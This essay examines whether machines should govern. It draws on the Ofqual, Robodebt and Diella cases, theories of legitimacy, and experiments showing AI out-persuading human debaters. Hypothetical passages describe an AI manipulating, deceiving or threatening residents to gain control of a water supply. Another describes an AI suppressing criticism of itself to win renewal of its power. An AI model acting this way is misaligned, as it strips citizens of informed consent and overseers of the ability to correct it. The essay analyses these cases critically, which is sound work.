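England cancelled its school exams in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked their pupils in each subject.

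For most A-level entries, the exams that decide university places, Ofqual's model then worked like this:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils had got in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. Give out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

The teacher's expected grade counted only if the class was small. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was therefore unlikely to get it, however good their work was. Pupils in very small classes received their teachers' grades, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of pupils will do. Private schools have more such classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for comprehensives.

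Ofqual published the results on 13 August. About 39 per cent of A-level grades, or 280,000, were lower than teachers had expected. Ofqual was right that teachers had been generous, since their grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 to 38 per cent. But it produced plausible national results by giving many students grades that nobody could justify to them.

Outside experts had few chances to catch this earlier. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two advisers in April but objected to the confidentiality agreement required of them. Pupils could not appeal just because a teacher had predicted a better grade.

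Pupils protested in the streets and some prepared to go to court. On 17 August, four days after the algorithm's grades came out, Ofqual and the government gave everyone the higher of the two grades. Pupils had all got their results on the same morning, knew roughly what they deserved and could compare notes with their friends, but people who got Robodebt letters opened them alone and often assumed the mistake was their own.

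### Faults of the machine and faults of the officials

The software did not malfunction in any of these three cases. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, and Ofqual's model kept the national spread of grades near the target, as its makers intended. People chose to average incomes, include nationality, demand a whole year's benefit back, and put the national spread of grades ahead of individual pupils.

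The machines still mattered, however. Robodebt's software made it practical to apply a bad shortcut to hundreds of thousands of people. The Dutch model made officials' suspicions look objective, much as Wiener had feared in 1964, and it gave no reasons that anyone could dispute. Its use of nationality was a fault in the model itself, although people had put it there.

A supporter of delegation can argue that these cases are evidence against human government. The machines were crude, and ministers and civil servants gave them foolish instructions, then hid or ignored the warnings. A capable modern system asked to estimate someone's fortnightly income would probably point out that it can't be worked out from a yearly total. It might also have told the Australian cabinet about the legal problem, which some human advisers did not do.

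That is a good argument for giving ministers better advice, but a weaker one for removing people from the decision, because somebody still has to set the system's aim. A cleverer system told to recover as much money as possible at the lowest cost could have found more people who were unlikely to fight back. The reply also leaves out that people outside the system, including pupils, lawyers and journalists, ended the failures in all three countries. They could see the harm and had some means of making officials stop.

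These three scandals are famous because they went badly, so we cannot infer from them how often automation fails. They are better evidence of how large a failure can become. Software works out millions of tax bills and pensions every year without prompting an inquiry, and officials can cause a disaster without an algorithm. British immigration staff did so when they treated long-settled members of the Windrush generation, who had come from the Caribbean as lawful residents, as if they had no right to stay.

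### Many small errors or one large one

An average error rate hides that last point, as an invented example shows. Suppose a benefits agency decides a million cases a year, and its caseworkers judge independently and each get 5 per cent of their cases wrong. Together they would make about 50,000 errors a year, and chance alone would hardly ever move that total by more than a thousand.

The agency could replace them with one system that normally errs in 2 per cent of cases, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it misjudge 60 per cent for the whole year. Its average is

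0.99 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 600,000 = 25,800 errors a year.

| | Errors in a normal year | Errors in a year with the fault | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent caseworkers | 50,000 | No common fault | 50,000 |
| One system | 20,000 | 600,000 | 25,800 |

Judged only by average errors, the agency should buy the system, which makes roughly half as many as the old caseworkers. That would remain true until the yearly chance of a fault rose above about 5 per cent. But in 99 years out of 100 the staff would see the system make clearly fewer errors than the caseworkers did, so a long run of good results would not show that the fault was absent. The fault has nearly a 10 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten years.

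Six hundred thousand errors in one year do more damage than the same number spread over twelve years. If the agency's appeals office can hear 50,000 cases a year, it would need twelve years to hear them all. Families would miss their rent at the same time, and charities that can help a few thousand people would face hundreds of thousands in need.

The number of errors depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the fault. If the agency finds and repairs it after a month, the year ends with about 68,000 errors, which is bad but not far above what the caseworkers made every year. If the fault lasts four years, the total reaches 2.4 million. Staff could find it by checking a random hundred decisions against the facts, since they would expect about 60 mistakes instead of 2. But they would need to know how to judge a case without the system, a skill they could lose once it does all the work.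 Their superiors would also have to act on the findings, and Robodebt's managers failed to act even though they had enough warnings.

The example overly favors the caseworkers by treating them as independent. Real officials share a manual, a training course and a minister. Dutch officials made the same harsh decision thousands of times because they had all learned the same reading of the law. But a caseworker can at least object to a result that looks absurd, and an agency with several hundred caseworkers has several hundred people who might.

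### Albania's AI minister

Albania is the country most often said to have put an AI system in its government. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI "minister" that would manage and award all public contracts, according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). Rama said this would make tenders completely free of corruption. Corruption in tenders is a serious problem in Albania, and the idea has some appeal because software has no relatives to favor.

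Diella had started work that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list it among the ministers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The system appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and gave a speech saying it was constitutional, while the opposition banged on desks and walked out.

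More than a year later, nobody has shown that Diella decides anything about a public contract. In practice, it still helps people use government services. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) lists more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents as of November 2026. In procurement, its task is to "contribute" to reform. DW reported during 2026 that it technically remained a chatbot, with no public evidence of independent decisions. According to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), the head of the procurement agency said that September that the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been drafted.

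Officials therefore still run the tenders and choose the winners. The government's plans for Diella have also become more modest. In November 2026 Rama announced a new model of central purchasing, in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes how Diella would keep a virtual file on each company, so that bidders don't have to gather the same papers every time. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that, contrary to what people first heard, the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand.

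If these plans succeed, a system that compares thousands of bids might spot suspicious prices that an overworked official would miss, and companies that lost would have a record to examine. But the system would only advise officials, or do little more than that, rather than make final decisions as a minister does.

The people who build such a system can also be corrupt, and a machine that takes no bribes offers little protection if a corrupt person can change its settings. Prosecutors are investigating the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, and accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders and that, as of August, the case was still open and nobody had been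 indicted.

On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request from 39 opposition members to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention the virtual minister, Diella. It published its reasons on 9 November. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* reports that the court found Diella to be a platform that helps process tender data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Diella is not a member of the cabinet, and the official who holds the legal power remains responsible for anything done through it.

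The judges also set conditions for any use of AI in public administration. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* lists a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias, and the power to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Officials may not use the technology to escape responsibility. Both Robodebt and the Dutch risk model would have had trouble meeting those conditions.

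The court did not rule on whether the government had acted constitutionally in presenting Diella as a minister, because it held that the members had no standing to bring that dispute. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the question, and that a minister must be a human who can answer politically and legally for the decisions made in that office.

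## Whether good decisions or popular support give a machine the right to govern

The two dissenting judges in Albania objected to a machine minister however well it might handle tenders. Their concern was legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others. People often obey rulers who lack this right, such as military governments, so obedience does not prove legitimacy. Supporters of delegation usually argue that a machine would have the right to rule because it would decide better than we do, or because we would agree to its rule. Competence is a good reason to take a machine's advice but a poor reason to let it rule, and our agreement counts for less the more the machine did to produce it.

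### When rationality justifies a government

Capriati asks whether people would hand government to a machine that they considered more rational than anyone else. He answers that a government's rationality justifies its power only for people who believe four things:

1. Some decisions are better than others.
2. What makes a decision better does not depend on how the government reached it.
3. The government is able to discover which decisions are better.
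4. This ability is what justifies the government.

Capriati gives the example of a government that makes decisions by reading coffee grounds. On this view, it could be justified if people were willing to assume and demonstrate that coffee grounds carry relevant information. He is mainly explaining why people accept a government, so the public could believe all four things about a machine that actually governed badly. He leaves it to other researchers to study whether real machines or politicians are rational.

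People can also reject the conditions. The three readers who disagree about the library window could toss a coin, fight, vote, or let whoever sits nearest choose. Someone may favour a vote simply because they think everyone should have a say, whatever they think of the nearest person's judgement. Some questions also have no answer independent of the people deciding. Unlike whether a defendant will return to court, whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool may depend largely on what the residents want once they have argued about it.

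Those who do accept the conditions will favour different governments, depending on whose rationality they trust.

| Whose rationality people trust | Form of government | How it reaches decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Aggregative democracy | An election adds up citizens' separate preferences |
| The group | Deliberative democracy | Citizens argue with one another and may change their minds |
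| The machine | Machine-government | A machine collects and weighs people's preferences and turns them into a decision |

Capriati's machine-government is milder than Dubarle's because the machine starts from what people say they want. But the machine or its makers must decide how much each person's wishes count, which gives the machine a good deal of power. Capriati accepts that rationality alone is not enough, and mentions transparency and users' ability to check the results as further conditions.

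### A duty to consult a better judge

In his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. If he is right, officials have a duty to the public to use good methods as well as to work hard. They would also have a duty to consult a machine that was ethically sound and provably made better decisions, unless they had an exceptional reason not to.

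Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling describe the kind of mistake such a machine might prevent. Research on 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small, and the Gates Foundation spent about $1.7 billion creating more small schools. But the worst schools also tended to be small, because averages vary more when they cover fewer pupils. Everyone involved meant well, but a competent statistical adviser would have noticed the problem.

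Critics object that nobody can punish a machine for a bad decision. People harmed by a decision need someone they can compel to put it right. Robodebt's officials already had the correction they needed, but only a court case made them act on it. One reply to the critics is that accountability is useful for preventing the next mistake, and that a correction to one machine can reach every copy, whereas politicians repeat their predecessors' mistakes. This is a fair point about learning, but it doesn't explain how people already harmed could force anyone to act.

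The duty is also only to consult the machine, which would leave it an adviser. To show that the machine should decide, its supporters need a further premise that links knowledge to authority.

### Why knowing best does not make anyone boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. But he argues that this knowledge does not by itself give those people the right to rule, and he calls the inference that it does the expert/boss fallacy.

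He developed the point in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted to give economic experts more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considers the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, Catholics would have the right to rule if their beliefs were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would need to decide whether they were. Estlund thinks this is clearly wrong, and no better with economists in place of Catholics. He proposes that expertise justifies authority only when the claim to expertise is acceptable to people with a wide range of views that are neither crazy nor vicious, although many of those views will be mistaken.

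In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test nearly assumed democracy from the outset. Other critics add that the test would rule out democracy too, since some sane and decent people reject majority rule. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would, and that some bosses are legitimate. Majority rule has one advantage on his test, because the losers do not have to admit that the winners are wiser.

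A machine would share some of that advantage. Extra votes for graduates would rank other citizens below them, while a machine placed above everyone would leave citizens equal to one another. Estlund also worried that educated people might share a trait that limits their moral understanding. A machine has no class or religion, but its developers chose the text it learned from and the behaviour they rewarded, so a reasonable person could suspect that it favours some people. Estlund's test requires only that this suspicion be reasonable, even if it is mistaken.

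In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without that test. An expert's instructions are worth obeying only if following them is easier than working out for oneself what to do. He argues that in a society with many outlooks, citizens will normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. A devout farmer and a secular trade unionist might sensibly follow machines with different training, and then neither machine would have authority over both.

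Joseph Raz's theory of authority would more readily allow a machine to govern. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need to understand its record but not its reasoning, much as patients follow a pharmacist's instructions about a dose. Rost (2026) replies in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people must still be able to judge that record for themselves, and that this becomes harder as the ruler's abilities exceed theirs.

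Rost thinks that most theories of legitimate government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Philip Pettit, for example, defines freedom as the absence of anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere with us, even if they never use it. By this definition, even a benevolent machine would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost tests an imaginary superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might deal with two of these, by limiting the machine's remit and making the arrangement more resilient. Rost sees no institutional remedy for the other two, domination and reasons that citizens cannot understand, and thinks they require new political theory. These conclusions concern a machine far beyond human abilities, not today's systems for processing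 benefit claims, which an auditor can still check.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that software much more ordinary than a superhumanly rational machine can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate and to understand what is happening, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

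Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses. The company's software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products lie side by side. Everyone understands the purpose, but nobody can find anything without a computer's directions. He fears that tax and welfare offices could become as dependent on computers by adopting one useful system after another. He thinks taxpayers need to be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so. They don't need to examine every line of code.

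Danaher does not want governments to get rid of these systems. They can help understaffed tax offices find evasion, and carefully built ones might treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases. He weighs those benefits against the loss of understanding, and is rather pessimistic about getting the benefits without the loss.

Some critics think Danaher exaggerates the loss. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many decision systems use fairly simple models, and that researchers have promising ways of explaining particular outputs of the complicated ones. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity does not remove legitimacy by itself, but does when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own duties to the public. He doubts that algorithms are subject to those duties in the relevant sense. But a government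 that installs an algorithm surely keeps its own duties. The earlier scandals provide some evidence for both sides. Robodebt did enormous harm with a method that anyone could check by hand, while the unexplained flags in the Dutch case support Danaher's worry.

Courts already supervise bodies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American judges handle expert agencies. A judge who cannot tell whether a safety limit is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones invented afterwards. Before making a rule, an agency must usually let affected people comment. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.

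Caputo suggests similar rules for AI systems that help to govern AI, and they would also suit a benefits office. The rule that reasons must be true would be the hardest to enforce, because a language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### Decisions that need a person to answer for them

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human being must take part in making certain government decisions, and that better explanations or a later review would not be enough. The paper develops the idea of a "non-delegable core" of government, which Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed in 2025. This core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

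Engin and colleagues base their argument on the difference between inspecting a decision and holding someone responsible for it. An auditor can examine everything a machine did, but the public can sanction or remove only people. This argument does not claim that people decide better than machines, so it differs from the one the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made in the 1970s. He argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom, an objection that a sufficiently good machine might overcome.

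Engin and colleagues argue that the machine's decisions in the core would not really belong to the people who wrote its rules, because the core consists of exactly those decisions for which nobody could write adequate rules beforehand. They also reject using a second AI system to supervise the first, because this lengthens the chain of responsibility without ending it in a person. They take most seriously the objection that machines can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that these advantages improve the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

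Engin and colleagues are right that a well-documented decision can still leave nobody responsible. But the core they describe is very wide, since even parking fines and tax bills rest on coercive power. They leave others to work out where the boundary lies in areas such as welfare and immigration. They also ask for more than ministers now provide. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions she never saw, and could in principle answer for a machine's decisions in the same way. Engin and colleagues would presumably reply that the officials below her are also people, who can refuse an order or lose their jobs.

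The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) offers another reason to keep those officials. It describes government bodies as places where people with different perspectives and incentives contest decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. Replacing all those people with one machine would remove that resistance, even if a minister signed everything the machine produced.

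Keeping people in charge also has a drawback, which grows as machines improve. Most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, so requiring a judge to make a real choice may mean jailing some people unnecessarily. If the judge simply follows the machine to avoid such mistakes, the judge's role becomes a formality. The drawback seems worth accepting for a decision to take a child from its parents, which nobody can fully undo. For a parking fine, a quick appeal to a person should be enough.

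### A machine that drafts and people who approve

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried an arrangement in which a machine does the writing and people keep the decision. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who traced legitimate law to discussion among free and equal citizens. It works like this:

1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a political or social question.
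2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. Another model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system looks for the one likely to win the broadest approval.
4. The members criticise the resulting statement, and the machine revises it.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* summarises the results. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They found the machine's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly better or worse at including the minority's. Groups disagreed less after using the machine, but not after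 discussions without a mediator. The findings held in a citizens' assembly representative of the country's population.

Capriati uses the Habermas Machine as his example of machine-government, but its users can reject what it writes, so it resembles a system that needs human approval. Much of Estlund's objection therefore doesn't apply, because nobody has to accept that the machine knows best. Danaher's worry also applies less, since people can read and judge a short statement without knowing how the software produced it.

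The machine still has power over what people get to approve. Its designers built it to maximise approval ratings, and the most popular statement may be the least useful. For instance, 90 of 100 residents might endorse "The town should treat cyclists and drivers fairly", while only 60 would endorse a cycle lane on the high street. A machine built only to maximise approval would choose the statement about fairness, which doesn't settle whether to build the lane.

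*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that designers build in a view of what deliberation is for when they choose the target, the training data and the method of combining opinions.

Tessler and colleagues now want to extend the method to very large groups. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), they limit the machine to finding common ground and leave other parts of deliberation to human moderators or separate systems. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives to deliberate for participants, who must otherwise read, write and return as a discussion develops. That would give busy people some influence, but someone who approves a statement after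 following the argument understands better what they are approving than someone who sent a representative.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

If competence does not give a machine the right to rule, people's agreement might, depending on how the machine won it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, and treats manipulation as a harmful form of it. Its definitions draw on earlier work by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues and by the philosopher Robert Noggle. The table applies them to an invented machine that is trying to gain control of a town's water supply.

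| Kind of influence | How it works | What the machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | It gives people relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine and reject | Publish its record on leaks, including its failures, and answer questions |
| Manipulation | It gets round or weakens people's ability to reason | Send alarming messages to anxious parents late at night |
| Deception, a special case of manipulation | It deliberately causes a false belief | Tell residents that their present water is poisoned when it is safe |
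| Coercion | It forcibly restricts people's options | Threaten to turn off the pumps unless they vote yes |

Noggle describes manipulation as putting someone into a "faulty mental state". Akbulut and colleagues add that the process always does some harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. The outcome need not be harmful, since someone can be manipulated into a good decision, or see through the attempt and ignore it.

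Their definition requires the manipulator to act deliberately, so it fits machines poorly. If developers reward a system for winning people's agreement, it may learn to use whatever works without anyone intending to mislead. Intention matters less when we ask whether consent counts than when we blame someone. Voters who had been drugged by accident, for example, would still be in no condition to vote.

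### Hard cases

These definitions do not settle every case. A machine might tell only part of the truth. Suppose 100 towns have let a machine run their water supply, and it went well in 10 and badly in 90. If the machine accurately describes only the 10 successes, residents who take them as typical will think the idea nearly always works. A barrister also presents one side, but the jury knows this and hears the other side. Choosing which facts to present is therefore compatible with rational persuasion if listeners know about the selection and can easily hear from opponents. A machine that lets them believe they have heard all the relevant facts is deceiving them.

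Another machine might make forty claims to a listener in a single conversation. Checking them at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours. Even if each claim had a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a 13 per cent chance that all forty were true. Akbulut and colleagues count persuasion as rational only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and this listener has had no chance to scrutinise it. A long government report contains far more claims, but its readers can stop, look something up or show it to an expert. The machine could offer the same protection by letting the listener set the pace and by identifying the few claims its conclusion depends on.

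A sincere appeal to emotion need not be manipulative. If a dam is about to fail, people downstream ought to be afraid, and a survivor's grief may help them understand what a flood is like. On Noggle's account, an appeal becomes manipulative when the emotion doesn't fit the facts, as when someone is made terrified of a tiny risk. Sincerity is harder to establish for a machine. If it says it is heartbroken, listeners may think it cares about them, but the emotion-like patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not show that the model feels anything. A machine can let a survivor's story move people without claiming to feel grief itself.

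Flattery is a clearer case of manipulation, even when it leads to a true belief. Suppose a machine tells a man that someone of his rare intelligence will see that the tap water is safe. The water is safe, he believes it, and he is better off. But the same praise could have convinced him that the water was poisoned, so he was lucky to end up with a true belief. Akbulut and colleagues would call this manipulation with a harmless outcome. Reminding him that, as a chemist, he could interpret the test results himself would have been different, because that compliment gives him a reason to look at the evidence.

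When a machine persuades people, it helps to ask whether its method would have worked equally well for a false claim. Flattery would, and so might making too many claims to check or leaving out facts without saying so, but evidence that people have time to check is less likely to.

### When consent won by a machine counts

Patients who consent to surgery must understand what the surgeon will do and be free to refuse. Engin and colleagues argue that political consent similarly requires people to have a practical ability to understand and influence the arrangements that govern them. Without that ability, people only appear to consent because they have no alternative.

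A machine could meet this standard by asking to run one public service for a fixed period, arguing honestly, facing critics with enough money and expertise to challenge it, and winning a vote. That consent would carry real weight, and it would be condescending to tell the voters they could not have meant it. Some people would still not have consented, including those who voted no and children too young to vote. This is also true of elected governments, but their opponents can hope to win the next election.

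Now imagine a machine that asks for the power to choose the news every citizen sees, arguing correctly that false medical rumours are killing people. Its critics get equal time in the debate, and 60 per cent vote to give it this power for a year. During that year, it ranks most articles criticising it so low that hardly anyone reads them. When it asks for a renewal, 90 per cent vote in favour.

The renewal is weaker evidence that the machine deserves power than its win in the open debate, even if it looks like a stronger mandate. Suppose again that people at first give the machine an even chance of deserving power. If a deserving machine has an 80 per cent chance of winning the open debate and an undeserving one has a 40 per cent chance, a win raises the probability that the machine is deserving to 67 per cent. Once it controls the news, either kind of machine might have a 95 per cent chance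 of renewal, so being renewed would leave the probability at 67 per cent, however large the majority.

Even an honest machine could silence its opponents. If voters have asked it to suppress misinformation and it judges that it is governing well, criticism of its work will look to it like misinformation, and it could suppress that criticism by conscientiously following its instructions.

One defence is that people are entitled to limit what they hear. A newspaper's subscribers let an editor choose their news, and some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. But the subscribers can still read other papers, and the gamblers' friends can still tell them they have made a mistake. Citizens who let a machine control all their news may no longer be able to find out that they chose the wrong machine. Their vote can give it authority for the agreed year, but not over the debate about its own renewal.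 Engin and colleagues hold more generally that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents later challenge. They also say that algorithmic ranking of content needs continuous monitoring, because millions of choices that each seem harmless can together narrow what the public knows.

Voters could give the machine a smaller job, such as removing known hoaxes, and have an independent body run the debate before each vote on whether to keep it in that job. Many democracies have rules to stop governments from dominating broadcasting. The rules would have to be stricter for a machine that chose different news for each citizen, because neighbours could not easily find out what news none of them had been shown.

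### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It also bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

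Akbulut and colleagues point out that this defines the offence mainly by its outcome. Flattery that leads to a true belief would normally be legal, because it harms nobody significantly. The limit is reasonable, since a ban on all manipulation would catch a great deal of ordinary advertising. But they warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. A system that slightly influenced millions of voters would be a difficult case. The Act does count harm to groups, but a regulator would have to show that electing one lawful party instead of another was a significant harm. Elsewhere the Act regulates systems intended to influence elections but does not ban them outright.

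Article 5 also does not prohibit rational persuasion, as is right in a free society, and it sets no general limit on how much power people may give a machine that has persuaded them. The machine that chose everyone's news won its first vote by fair argument, and in the following year it told no lies and threatened nobody. To stop it under Article 5, a regulator would have to prove that its ranking of articles was purposefully manipulative and had caused or would probably cause significant harm.

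## How well AI systems win people over

Supporters of delegation also claim that machines can win people over by argument. AI systems can now do this in typed conversations, where they change people's views more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. They seem to do it mostly by making far more factual claims than a person could in the same time, and people are bad at noticing which claims are false. There is much less evidence of this ability outside experiments, probably because few people want to spend ten minutes discussing politics with a campaign's chatbot.

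### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with a language model instructed to argue for the statement, and rated their agreement again. The team compared these final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

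Researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and collected 76,977 responses. Some people held more than one conversation, so there were fewer participants than responses. Felix Simon (2026) gives the number of participants as more than 42,000 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically shifted people's views by 9 or 10 points. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them 41 per cent more.

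The team then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others. In one method, they trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive.

| Change | Points added to the shift |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
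| OpenAI's later training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply with the best prediction (open models) | 2.3 |
| Sending the reply with the best prediction (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter's personality, which many people have feared AI would do, added the least to its persuasiveness. Training added more, and made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Keeping the largest models from people who would misuse them would therefore not stop those people from getting an AI this persuasive.

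AI systems were more persuasive when instructed to use facts than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by roughly 0.3 points for each extra claim.

The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent were accurate, according to an automated check whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The team estimated that a system with all the most persuasive settings would shift views by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them (30 per cent) inaccurate. The average system in the experiments made 5.6 claims, about one of them (16 per cent) inaccurate.

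The falsehoods do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the team work, suggests instead that a model that must keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using worse ones. If so, rewarding a model only for changing minds could unintentionally make it less honest.

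A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift in their views. That is a lot for one short conversation, though most of the effect had gone.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

These results did not show whether a skilled person would have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. Listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person.

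The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
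|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI also converted more opponents. Of the listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In the contests with debaters and the public, the team estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI average.

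The team then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made 54 per cent more checkable claims but gained only about 1 point, which may have been chance.

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked much better. In the first contest, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to keep to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

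This is good evidence that AI's advantage lies in volume and speed, since the same models with the same instructions lost their lead when limited to short, slow messages. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because it limited length and pace together. It does suggest that a fairly simple safeguard, holding political chatbots to similar limits, would probably leave them about as persuasive as an expert human.

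Hackenburg and colleagues mention several reasons why more claims might persuade more people. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that answers a listener's doubt, which would be a good reason for the listener to change their mind. Or listeners may take its length as a sign of a strong case, which would be a much worse reason, because anyone can produce a long list for a bad case.

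Other results from the experiment suggest that listeners were not checking what they heard. They were about as likely to feel lied to when a persuader's claims were true as when they were false. False claims were about as strongly associated with changed minds as true ones, and listeners who heard them felt they had learned just as much. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims, including the time to type a reply. Real systems are therefore already close to the imaginary machine that made forty claims in one conversation.

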